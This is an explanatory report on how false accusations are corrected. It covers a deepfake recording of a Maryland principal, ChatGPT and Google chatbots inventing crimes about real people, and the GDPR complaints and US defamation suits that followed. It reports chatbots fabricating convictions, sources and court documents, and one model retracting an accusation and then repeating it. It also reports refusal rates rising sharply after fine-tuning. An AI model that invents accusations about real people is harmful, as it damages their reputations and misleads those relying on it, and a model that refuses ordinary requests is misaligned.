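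Their cases call for different remedies. The correction had never reached Malone's friend, so the problem was r, the share of the audience that a correction reaches. It had reached Sharon and changed what she believed when she stopped to think, but she was still angry. Her reaction resembles that of viewers in deepfake experiments who knew a video was fake and were still influenced by it. It reminded the reporter of something people often say about misinformation, that even if a story isn't real, it shows what they think the other side believes. A forensic report can't refute that, because it isn't a claim about whether the story is real.

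This evidence is all anecdotal. A reporter looking into why people still believed a fake was bound to notice those who did, and the interviews can't show whether they make up a fiftieth of Pikesville or half of it. The judge who sentenced Darien said that a "good section of the community" would always look at Eiswert differently. That was an informed impression, but nobody had measured how many residents felt that way. A survey asking residents about Eiswert and, for comparison, a principal nobody had accused would have cost little, and other victims could have learned a great deal from it.

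The evidence that the accusation remained in circulation is firmer. When Kushner published his article in late August 2024, many of the original posts calling for Eiswert's dismissal were still online, including McKesson's, which also said he should lose his teaching licence.

### A different school

In July 2024 Eiswert became principal of Sparrows Point Middle School, in another part of the county, and his former school, Pikesville High, held a welcome ceremony for its new principal, April Franklin. He states in his lawsuit that he had no say in the transfer.

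His career otherwise survived. He kept his employer and his rank, unlike most of the teachers Hoyle and colleagues studied, many of whom never worked with children again. The teachers' accusers usually stood by what they had said, and no police chief announced that the evidence against them was forged. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that an emphatic official correction can save a livelihood even when it comes too late to save a particular job.

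At the sentencing in April 2025, more than a year after he was cleared, Eiswert said that he was slowly rebuilding his career and beginning to heal, but that "this experience will never leave me".

### Punishing the fabricator

Prosecuting the person who made a deepfake gives the victim a form of redress that someone accused by a chatbot cannot get. According to Fortune (2024), the authorities called this case one of the first of its kind in the country and asked for new laws. They charged Darien under existing laws with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school operations.

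Only the last charge, a misdemeanour, led to a conviction. On 28 April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to it as part of a deal and received four months in jail, out of a maximum of six. The offence concerns the running of a school, so his conviction was formally for harm to Pikesville High rather than to Eiswert's reputation.

The plea also left Eiswert without a confession, because an Alford plea involves no admission of guilt. Darien apologised in court and accepted responsibility "for my part", but added, "I just did what I thought was right". John Cox, the deputy state's attorney, told reporters afterwards that Darien was still not accepting full responsibility. An apology seems to improve how people see an exoneree, but the apology in those experiments came from the state and conceded the error. Darien's apology did not completely rule out that the recording was real for people who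 still wanted to believe it.

The investigation may have helped Eiswert more than the sentence did. It let detectives demand records from Google and search a phone, which produced evidence he could hardly have found himself. It also led to a public hearing at which the judge said it was "clear that he did not make that recording".

But a prosecution also burdens the victim. Darien's defence subpoenaed Eiswert's personnel file, and a judge allowed it, although Eiswert's lawyers called the subpoena an attempt to harass him. Eiswert declined to speak to Kushner while the case was pending, so the person with the best reason to publicise the correction was largely silent for a year.

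In November 2026, a federal judge sentenced Darien to 20 years in prison for sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). That case was separate, and the sentence does not redress the harm from the recording. However, news coverage of the sentence incidentally helped Eiswert by reminding readers that the recording was fake.

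### Two lawsuits

In January 2025, Eiswert sued Darien and two teachers who had shared the clip, accusing them of defamation. He also sued the school system, alleging that it was negligent in hiring Darien and in failing to correct the record. WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system* quotes his lawyers as writing that he had been "locked out of his email, cut off from colleagues, ostracized publicly".

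In late October 2025, a judge noted that the parties had resolved the case. The terms do not appear in the court records, and the school system did not disclose them. The Baltimore Banner filed a public records request for them, but Berman's 2026 review of the litigation still lists them as undisclosed. The settlement may have compensated Eiswert well, but the Pikesville community learned nothing new from it about whether the school system should have cleared him sooner.

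The accusation against Kathy Albert, the assistant principal, was harder to correct. The voice in the recording says "Kathy, I'm done", and listeners quickly concluded that she was the person listening in silence. According to the lawsuit she filed on 1 June 2026, which was still pending when Berman wrote, people called for her resignation and threatened her online. In June 2024 she moved to another school to escape public attention. She also alleges that the top search results for her name still lead to the clip.

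These are one side's claims, but they point to a weakness in the correction. The police announcement cleared Eiswert by name, but people had to infer that it also cleared Albert. News stories about the fake may even have tied her name to it more firmly, since articles that debunk the recording also show up in searches about it. Besides damages, she is asking for a public apology, which would be the first correction to address her own case.

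### A message that only a court needed to believe

A later case in Florida had a much smaller audience. Melissa Sims, a nurse, called the police after finding her home damaged, but deputies arrested her for battery when her former boyfriend said she had attacked him. A court ordered her to have no contact with him. He then produced a text message that he said she had sent, and the police arrested her again for violating the terms of her release. Sims says he made the message with AI. WFTV reports that investigators later determined the evidence "may have been fabricated".

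Prosecutors dropped the charge over her release in early 2025, and she was acquitted of battery that December, about a year after the couple separated, according to a short summary in The Gentle Light's *Innocent woman jailed after alleged fake AI texts*. The case is less well documented than Eiswert's. The text only "may have been" fabricated, whereas the evidence in Eiswert's case included a traced email account and a cloning subscription. The acquittal resolved the battery charge but did not establish where the text came from.

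If Sims's account is right, a fake can do serious harm with only a few readers if they can put someone in jail. She told LaGrone, in *AI-generated videos, pictures and sound are posing a challenge for courts*, that the experience made her think of suicide for the first time in her life. Her correction had one advantage over Eiswert's, because the prosecutors and the court who had acted on the accusation also withdrew it. Most of the public first heard of the message when reporters covered it as a suspected fake, whereas the Pikesville recording drew millions of plays more than three months before the correction.

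## A Norwegian man's complaint about ChatGPT, and how a model can be corrected

The recording of Eric Eiswert was a single file, so the police could examine it once and announce a result that held for every copy, but a chatbot's accusation has no original to examine. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, faced this problem after he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?"

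noyb (2025), a data protection campaign group in Vienna, reproduces the answer in the complaint it filed for him. According to ChatGPT, two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It named Holmen as their father, and stated that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

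None of this happened, and nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap between the invented boys was similar to a real one between two of his sons. The complaint does not explain where these details came from, and some may have been right by chance. They still made the story worse for him, because they clearly identified him and a neighbour who knew the family would have recognised several of them as true.

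Holmen said in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that he feared some people think there is "no smoke without fire". He wrote to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb took his case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union law that also applies in Norway. Its accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have an organisation rectify inaccurate data about them. Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression.

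Holmen's complaint relies on the accuracy principle. It asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and train its model further to produce accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

noyb wanted the case to stay in Norway. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office, where it could find only 22 employees on LinkedIn, had no real say over the model, and it accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies "by inaction". The argument failed. By the end of June 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. The case log that noyb keeps has no entry after that, and in late November 2026 it still listed the complaint as pending, 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong, went from Austria to Ireland in the same way. noyb's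 *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the log for that case, showed no decision after 19 months.

In the birth date case, noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it from appearing in answers to certain prompts. noyb argues that blocking leaves the false information in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to others.

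That reply would clearly be right about a database. A hospital with the wrong blood group on file has to correct the record, even if nobody has opened it. But it is less clear that ChatGPT ever held a false record about Holmen. OpenAI maintains that its models don't store copies of the text they learn from, and no honest source could have reported a murder that never happened. If the falsehood arose only when ChatGPT generated the answer, then blocking the answer stops the inaccuracy. But a model that would still produce the story without the filter has hardly been corrected. noyb also points out that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so the false answer may itself have become training data.

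European regulators have been clearer about disclaimers, which OpenAI also offered. A task force of EU data protection authorities concluded that OpenAI's warnings to users were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Chiara (2025) reports that Italy's authority found OpenAI in breach of the same principle, among others, in November 2024 and fined it €15 million. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer had no detectable effect on readers in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which suggests that the regulators were right not to rely on it.

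The most detailed official view on blocking so far comes from Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises an investigation by the federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about them. But they accept in the full report that blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction" in some cases. The federal regulator considered the problem conditionally resolved after OpenAI added newer measures, but it relied largely on OpenAI's own account of them, and the investigation did not assess later models. Canadian law also differs from the GDPR, so Ireland need not reach the same conclusion.

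### Why there is no sentence to retract

A newspaper can retract a sentence it has published, but a language model generates its sentences anew for each answer. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. It uses them to compute a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. After "Holmen was", the next word might be "born" or "convicted". If it is "convicted", the model continues the text to fit, adding a crime, victims and a prison sentence.

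So nobody can simply delete the claim about the pond from the model. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that each adjustment in training depends on all the earlier ones, and that it has no index of which text changed which weights.

The randomness also makes it hard to know whether a correction has worked. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of answers to a question about someone still contain a false accusation. A checker who asks ten times has a 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 90%, of seeing no accusation and could honestly but wrongly report that the problem had gone. If 200 people ask over the following years, the chance that at least one of them reads the accusation is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

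OpenAI checks whether the model outputs a disputed claim before acting on a complaint, and it asks for links to the chats in question. Anyone who finds a false accusation about themselves should therefore save the conversation, since they may not be able to get the model to repeat it. A complaint about one false answer may not prevent a different one, and the American activist Robby Starbuck has described sending repeated notices about chatbots' claims.

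### Blocking a name

The bluntest fix is to filter the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to print the name David Mayer. Ars Technica, whose explanation the AI Incident Database reproduces, attributed this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the text before it reached the user. TechSpot lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

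At least two of these people had been victims of hallucinations. ChatGPT had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. It had linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. In a reader comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023, after OpenAI settled with Hood.

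A filter of this kind is hard to bypass by rewording a prompt. TechSpot found that typing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not work. But the filter applied only to ChatGPT's own website and apps. Willison (2024) noted that it did not affect the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A recruitment tool that used the API could still have received the old falsehoods about Hood, because the model itself had not changed.

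The filter also blocked much more than the accusation. It blocked the names in any context, so ChatGPT could not discuss Turley's legal writing or anyone else named Jonathan Turley. OpenAI now has a more precise tool for public figures, which blocks one particular detail and lets accurate ones through. Blocking the whole name may work well for a private person with an unusual name, such as Holmen, who probably doesn't need ChatGPT to say anything about him.

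People with common names have a worse problem. OpenAI adds someone to its blocklist only if it can verify that the disputed information relates to that person and nobody else. If it can't, it neither corrects nor blocks the claim. The Canadian regulators in effect asked how often this happens, and got no figures. A false accusation that identifies its victim less clearly could harm more people, and it is harder for any of them to have it blocked.

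### Searching before answering

Holmen's case seems to have improved through a change that OpenAI made for all users. ChatGPT began to search the web when users asked who someone was, and according to noyb it then stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In such a system, software fetches web pages and gives the model their text along with the question. The model's weights stay the same, but the current text makes "convicted" a much less likely next word.

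OpenAI has since adapted this to handle complaints. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI can nudge the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. The Canadian regulators report OpenAI's claim that this "effectively addresses the risk" of inaccurate output. They accept the measure as part of an adequate system but note that search is not always switched on.

OpenAI tested GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, on requests for short biographies of notable people. Its error rate was 3.7% without search and 1.0% with search. Search cut errors by nearly three-quarters in this test, but neither figure shows how many of the errors were accusations.

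The improvement is smaller when the web has little information about a person, or misleading information. Popchanovska and colleagues note that a search-based answer depends on the quality, coverage and timeliness of its sources. They cite research in which AI tools from two major legal publishers, which have excellent sources, still hallucinated in more than 17% of queries. A search on Martin Bernklau would find real articles in which his name appears next to real crimes, and that pairing seems to have caused Copilot's error. DLN News (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers to a couple of later queries about Holmen left out the murder accusation but contained other falsehoods.

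For many private people, then, the best protection may be to put accurate information about themselves online for the search to find. That is an odd thing to ask of someone who is complaining that a company published falsehoods about them, and they would give up their privacy by doing it.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the answers they want. noyb asks for this in Holmen's complaint, and OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may try fine-tuning when it has confirmed an error. A private person has no public biography for the model to get right, so it usually makes sense to train the model to refuse to describe them.

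OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private or sensitive information, and reported that in its own tests this worked 98% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4. The regulators had no independent confirmation of these figures. They also noted that the training covered information such as home addresses, but that OpenAI had not measured whether the models would still output opinions or rumours about people. A made-up conviction is not private information in that sense, since a real one would be on the public record.

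A developer who trains a model never to accuse innocent people could easily end up with one that won't summarise a real trial. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested their two models for excessive refusal. The smaller model refused 3.6% of requests after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5% after its last. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the requests deserved a refusal, so only the trend is informative, and the training had broader aims than preventing defamation.

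Popchanovska and colleagues also cite studies arguing that training on human feedback may hide bad behaviour without removing it. If so, the accusation could return under an unusual prompt or in another language. The Apertus models showed some sign of this, because they reliably rejected the invented lawsuit in every language tested except Serbian.

### Editing what a model has learned

Knowledge editing comes closest to what most people probably imagine when they ask a company to correct its chatbot. Researchers make a small, calculated change to selected weights so that the model answers differently about one thing and otherwise behaves as before.

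An edit may not last, because companies keep training their models. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning often weakened edits. They generally decayed more in smaller models and when the fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. Training material rich in facts could make the decay worse. Fine-tuning tended to remove edits even when it left the edited layers unchanged. In some cases, the model then gave an answer that matched neither the original nor the correction.

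That last result means a company could remove the murder story about Holmen, fine-tune the model a month later for an unrelated purpose, and find that it now produced a third version of his life. The researchers propose two ways to reduce the decay. They also recommend testing whether edits survive everything later done to a model, because until companies do that, they can't know how long a correction will last.

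Editing is also better suited to correcting a mistaken fact than an invented story. If a model consistently gives a politician's birthday as 3 May when that date is wrong, the editor has a stable error to replace. A story that appears in only some answers is much harder to target.

Unlearning, a more ambitious approach, tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this is "not currently feasible" for its models. noyb agrees that it is difficult but argues that the law makes no exception for systems that are hard to correct. It says Holmen can't be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

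Even perfect unlearning might not help Holmen much. Unlearning removes the effect of training text, and there was presumably never any text about his killing anyone. A company could make the model unlearn his name altogether, but the research on rare names suggests that models are more likely to invent things about people who appear less often in their training data. Removing his name could make new fabrications about him more likely, unless the company also trained the model to decline to answer questions about him.

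The same doubt applies to a filter that OpenAI now uses to mask names, telephone numbers and other identifying details before training. The filter should stop models from learning real gossip about private people, which is a considerable benefit. Whether it also prevents fabrications depends on how a model responds when someone asks about a name that rarely appeared in its training data.

### New models, and how often they still invent accusations

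The fix that victims get is often a newer model. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and told the Canadian regulators that it did not build its current models on either of them. ChatGPT no longer uses the old models, whatever they would have produced about Holmen.

Replacing a model removes its old errors along with its old corrections. A blocklist can carry over because it sits outside the model, but the company has to redo any fine-tuning or editing. If people can download a model, old copies keep running on their computers after it is replaced. The Apertus team deals with this partly by registering those who download its models so that it can send them updates.

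Newer models also aren't always more accurate. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of factual questions about people, the company's models answered between 15.5% and 70% of questions correctly without web search, with an average of 41%. The lowest scorer, a small model called gpt-oss-20b, came out after the highest scorer, GPT-4.5. The remaining responses were not all false, since declining to answer also lowers a model's score. On OpenAI's later tests, however, GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the earlier o3.

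All of these tests count every error equally, so an invented murder counts the same as a wrong graduation year. Most of their questions are about people with a public record. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without measuring how accurate they were about individuals. When the regulators tried a model themselves, it wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project, and it gave the same answer when they asked it to confirm this.

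Before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026, the Apertus developers ran a more relevant test of what happens when a user looks up a real private person. Besides asking about the nonexistent lawsuit, they tried to get the models to write a biography that combined enough true detail to identify someone with false claims about that person's life, as ChatGPT had done to Holmen. The Apertus models refused in the vast majority of cases. Otherwise, they either added a disclaimer or wrote text that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person.

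Xu and colleagues judged this an improvement on other widely used open models, but they also found that results varied widely between languages and between names. They published neither percentages nor the number of names they tried. Even a low rate of false accusations would matter because chatbots are used so much. If a model made up a crime in one of every 100,000 answers about private individuals, and users asked ten million such questions a month, it would produce a hundred false accusations a month. Both numbers are hypothetical, because no developer has published the real ones. Developers could obtain them at little expense. For example, a company could estimate the rate by asking its model about several thousand consenting volunteers, many times each and in several languages, and counting the false accusations.

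### The people who have already asked

All of these fixes change only the model's future answers, so r, the share of past readers reached, is zero. When few people have read an accusation, preventing further harm may well be worth more than any correction, but it doesn't let those readers know that the accusation was false.

The fixes also do not necessarily remove the accusation itself. When noyb filed its complaint, the model had changed, but the conversation in which ChatGPT called Holmen a murderer still existed at a permanent link. The GDPR includes a duty to tell recipients about corrected data. In the heading of one request, noyb asks OpenAI to notify everyone who received the output, but in the paragraph under that heading, noyb asks only for the temporary restriction.

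Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone else received the story. Holmen may have been the only person who saw it before he and noyb made it public, and to have it denied he had to let newspapers print it next to his name. If a neighbour had asked ChatGPT the same question a week before he did, the neighbour would probably have learned that the story was false only through that news coverage.

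## American lawsuits over chatbot accusations

Holmen asked a regulator to make OpenAI correct its model. Several Americans in his position have instead sued for defamation. A successful claimant receives money and sometimes a court order forbidding the defendant to repeat the statement. OpenAI won such a case in Georgia in 2025. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss another case, against Google, but has not yet heard any evidence.

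### What a claimant must show

Defamation rules vary somewhat by state. For Delaware, Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements. The statement must be defamatory, someone other than the claimant must have received it, it must refer to the claimant, the recipient must understand why it is damaging, and it must cause injury. Lawyers call the second element publication. It requires only one recipient, so an answer in a private chat can qualify unless only the accused has read it.

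The claimant must also show fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public figures have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, ill will isn't required. The proof must be clear and convincing, and if the publisher is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This is difficult to show for a chatbot's answer, because nobody at the company reads it before the user does.

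### The journalist who checked

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT for an article about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, Riehl pasted in parts of the foundation's complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet, but after he tried the same link twice more, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

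Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* (Clements, 2025), ChatGPT had falsely identified him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer and produced what looked like a court document with a case number. Riehl called Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's executive vice president, who told him the story was untrue. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl took about an hour and a half to establish this and never published the claim.

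Walters sued OpenAI the next month. The court let the case go ahead at first, but on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order on all three.

One ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as a statement of fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses" before. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), Cason cited expert testimony that how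 Riehl prompted ChatGPT and his choice to ignore these warnings had contributed to the error. She added that the output did not defame Walters because Riehl did not believe it.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make even a careful developer liable for every error, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, which Cason said required evidence that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this particular output would probably be false.

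The last ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't recover punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, because he had not first asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume that a defamatory statement caused harm, but here that would also have required proof of actual malice.

On these facts, the accusation did Walters's reputation almost no harm. Clements reports that only Riehl, Gottlieb and Walters saw it, and all of them knew it was false. The claim came from Riehl's particular requests, so there is little reason to think other users received it. OpenAI also pointed out that Riehl took no action against Walters and never repeated the story as true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

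Walters was lucky, though, that the person who read the accusation was Riehl. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, so he presumably knew who its treasurer was, and he could phone a senior officer who knew the truth. Most people who look up a stranger's name have no such knowledge or contacts. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's survey of such cases, notes that the "reasonable reader" in defamation law has "time for reflection". But a real reader may want to decide quickly whether to hire someone.

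Cason's reasoning also assumes that an accusation does no harm if the reader disbelieves it. The experiments on invented candidates and on deepfakes suggest that it still can. This probably made no difference to Riehl, who already knew Walters, but it could matter for a stranger with no other impression of him.

Other courts may not follow the decision. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the decision rested on the specifics of Georgia law as well as constitutional principles. A state trial court's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, and few future claimants will concede that they suffered no damage.

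### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August, so no court decided whether Meta was at fault. Starbuck sued Google in October. He alleges that its chatbot Gemma told users in August that he had been at the Capitol.

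Starbuck (2025) alleges in his *Complaint* that he had been warning Google for almost two years. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and citing articles that did not exist. He posted about it on X the same day, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a retraction and a correction. A Google employee then contacted him for details. He posted again on 22 February 2024, and a senior director who worked on Bard then began following his account. Two days later, the employee who had contacted him wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

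The lawsuit concerns 22 outputs, the first generated two days after the second letter and the last on 17 October. According to Starbuck, Google's chatbots generated claims that women had accused him of rape, that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg over a parking space. The chatbots also made up names for accusers and attributed nonexistent articles to real journalists. Google has not argued that any of the claims are true.

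Starbuck also says that on 14 August, after a user challenged it, Gemma produced a retraction stating that it had fabricated the abuse claims and that nobody had accused him of sexual abuse. The same answer then described other invented complaints by the same nonexistent women, and later that day Gemma repeated the claim that several women had accused him of assault. If his account is accurate, a chatbot's retraction does very little to correct a false accusation, because it reaches only the person who challenged the answer and doesn't change what the chatbot outputs to the next user.

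Starbuck says two people approached him in 2025 because of what they had read. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his businesses when a member looked him up with Google's AI. She asked him, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?" He told her it wasn't, and showed her on his phone that other chatbots did not repeat the story. The other was a stranger who believed he had been at the Capitol. The complaint names neither person, and no court has heard from them. If the first story is true, his correction reached the woman who asked, and the rest of her group would have heard it only if she passed it on.

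His largest claim about the audience is much less reliable. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but the figure comes from Gemini, the chatbot that replaced Bard, and Google disputes it. A language model does not count its readers, so Gemini could have given a true figure only if Google had connected it to records of other users' conversations, and nothing in the complaint shows that it had. Another reason for doubt is that, by Starbuck's own account, Bard once said that Google had apologised to him, which Google had never done. Eugene Volokh, a law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), calls such statements "red herrings" and doesn't think a chatbot's output about the facts or the law counts as an admission by the company, or even as evidence.

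### What the Delaware judge decided

Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At this stage a judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations, and in Delaware the case can continue if he could possibly succeed, even if he probably won't. On 24 July 2026 Adams denied Google's motion in full. She found that Starbuck had alleged enough to continue, but did not find that Google had defamed him, or even that it had ignored his complaints. She also didn't decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

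On the element of publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 outputs, and that some might have appeared only in his own chats. It also found it odd that he asked the court to believe Gemini's figure when most of his case was that Gemini could not be trusted. Adams replied that it was at least possible that Google's AI tracks its users, counted them correctly and gave the number without improper prompting. She inferred from this that some of the 2.8 million had received the outputs. She also held that Starbuck did not yet have to name the two people who had approached him, though his lawyer accepted that they would probably have to give their names and testify later.

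This is weak evidence for a claim about millions of readers, and Adams seems to recognise that, since she notes that publication may be hard to prove. She described the 2.8 million figure as the "necessary link" between the outputs and their recipients, so other claimants whose chatbots had not produced such a number might have more trouble getting past this stage. However, Delaware judges have accepted descriptions of recipients as vague as "members of the community".

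Google relied on the Walters decision, but Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence and had asked whether the reader believed the output. In Delaware, a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand that it was damaging. Adams also put off considering Google's disclaimers because she did not know what they said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

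She allowed the allegation of actual malice for several reasons. A refusal to retract can count as evidence of malice, and so can invented sources. She had not seen the lawyers' letters, but they might have listed the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the chatbots. The posts on X concerned Bard, but Google had since merged Bard into Gemini. Claims Journal (2026) describes the whole suit as about Bard, although the 22 outputs date from more than a year after the merger.

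Adams also allowed a stranger theory to proceed, that Google deliberately built Gemini to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. The theory comes from text that Gemini produced. "Sensational as that theory may be", Adams wrote, she would not disregard it before seeing any evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes this as a chatbot allegedly informing on its own maker. A chatbot that can invent a shooting in a car park can just as easily invent a conspiracy by its makers, so the letters are much better evidence, provided their contents are what Starbuck says they are.

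On damages, Google argued that Starbuck had to allege actual harm under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams held that he had done so by describing his fear that someone might attack him or his family. Starbuck could therefore win without showing that anyone thinks worse of him. He will still have to show that Google caused the fear, which may be difficult because he says he was already receiving death threats over his activism.

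### What a notice changes

In these cases, a notice matters as evidence of what the company knew, but it does not create a separate legal duty to fix the chatbot. Cason held that OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT made mistakes in general was not enough. Starbuck alleges that Google knew its products were inventing crimes about him in particular. Volokh thinks this might amount to actual malice if Starbuck can prove that Google continued to publish such claims after executives and lawyers knew they were false.

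Even after a clear notice, the two sides can dispute what the company knew, because chatbots don't produce the same accusation each time. Suppose a company learns in July that its chatbot has falsely accused someone of assaulting a woman. In August the chatbot accuses the same person of assaulting a different woman in a different year. The company could truthfully say that it had never heard the second claim before, and the accused could reply that it already knew the chatbot was inventing assaults. Anyone who writes to a company would therefore do well to quote the false answers and describe the general pattern, for example that the chatbot keeps falsely accusing them of sexual offences. It would also help to ask for a correction, since Walters lost any chance of punitive damages by not doing so.

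The letter also needs to reach the right people. Google argued that a notice to its legal department did not show what the staff responsible for its AI knew. Adams would not dismiss the case on that basis, but Starbuck must eventually prove that the responsible people acted with malice. A private person who sent a similar letter would have an easier task, because showing that the company ignored it might be enough to prove negligence. Neither case tests this, because Cason treated Walters as a public figure and Starbuck accepts that he is one.

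James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews. He alleges that the overviews kept showing false claims about him long after he told the company about the errors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

### Whether disclaimers should protect the company

In Keene's case, as Law360's *Google* (2026) reports, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews convey facts because of the accompanying disclaimers. According to Goldman's blog, this kind of litigation is moot if that argument succeeds generally.

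The law protects statements that no reasonable reader would take as fact. According to AEI, the preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim against *Hustler* magazine over a parody in which he appeared to describe having sex with his mother, because the jury thought nobody would take it literally. But parody only works if readers can tell it's untrue, whereas people consult chatbots because they expect mostly true answers. If readers ignore a warning, as they seemed to in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, it should carry little weight when a court decides what they would have believed.

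A specific warning deserves more weight than a general one. ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link gave Riehl a reason to doubt any summary of the linked document. A general warning that chatbots can make mistakes appears beside true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help a reader tell which accusation to doubt.

### Time, money and the people who can sue

Walters lost his case after almost two years. Starbuck got past Google's first motion nine months after suing and 31 months after he first complained to the company, but he has not yet proved his claims. Employers and landlords usually make their decisions about an accused person long before a court rules.

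Legal costs also keep many people out of court. Walters told Clements that he did not appeal because he lacked the resources for a long legal fight. OpenAI's defence team had at least six lawyers from three firms, according to Goldman's blog. Starbuck has a large public following and three law firms representing him. A private person with neither would have to prove a lower level of fault, but would still have to pay for a lawyer and experts, or find a lawyer willing to work for a share of the damages.

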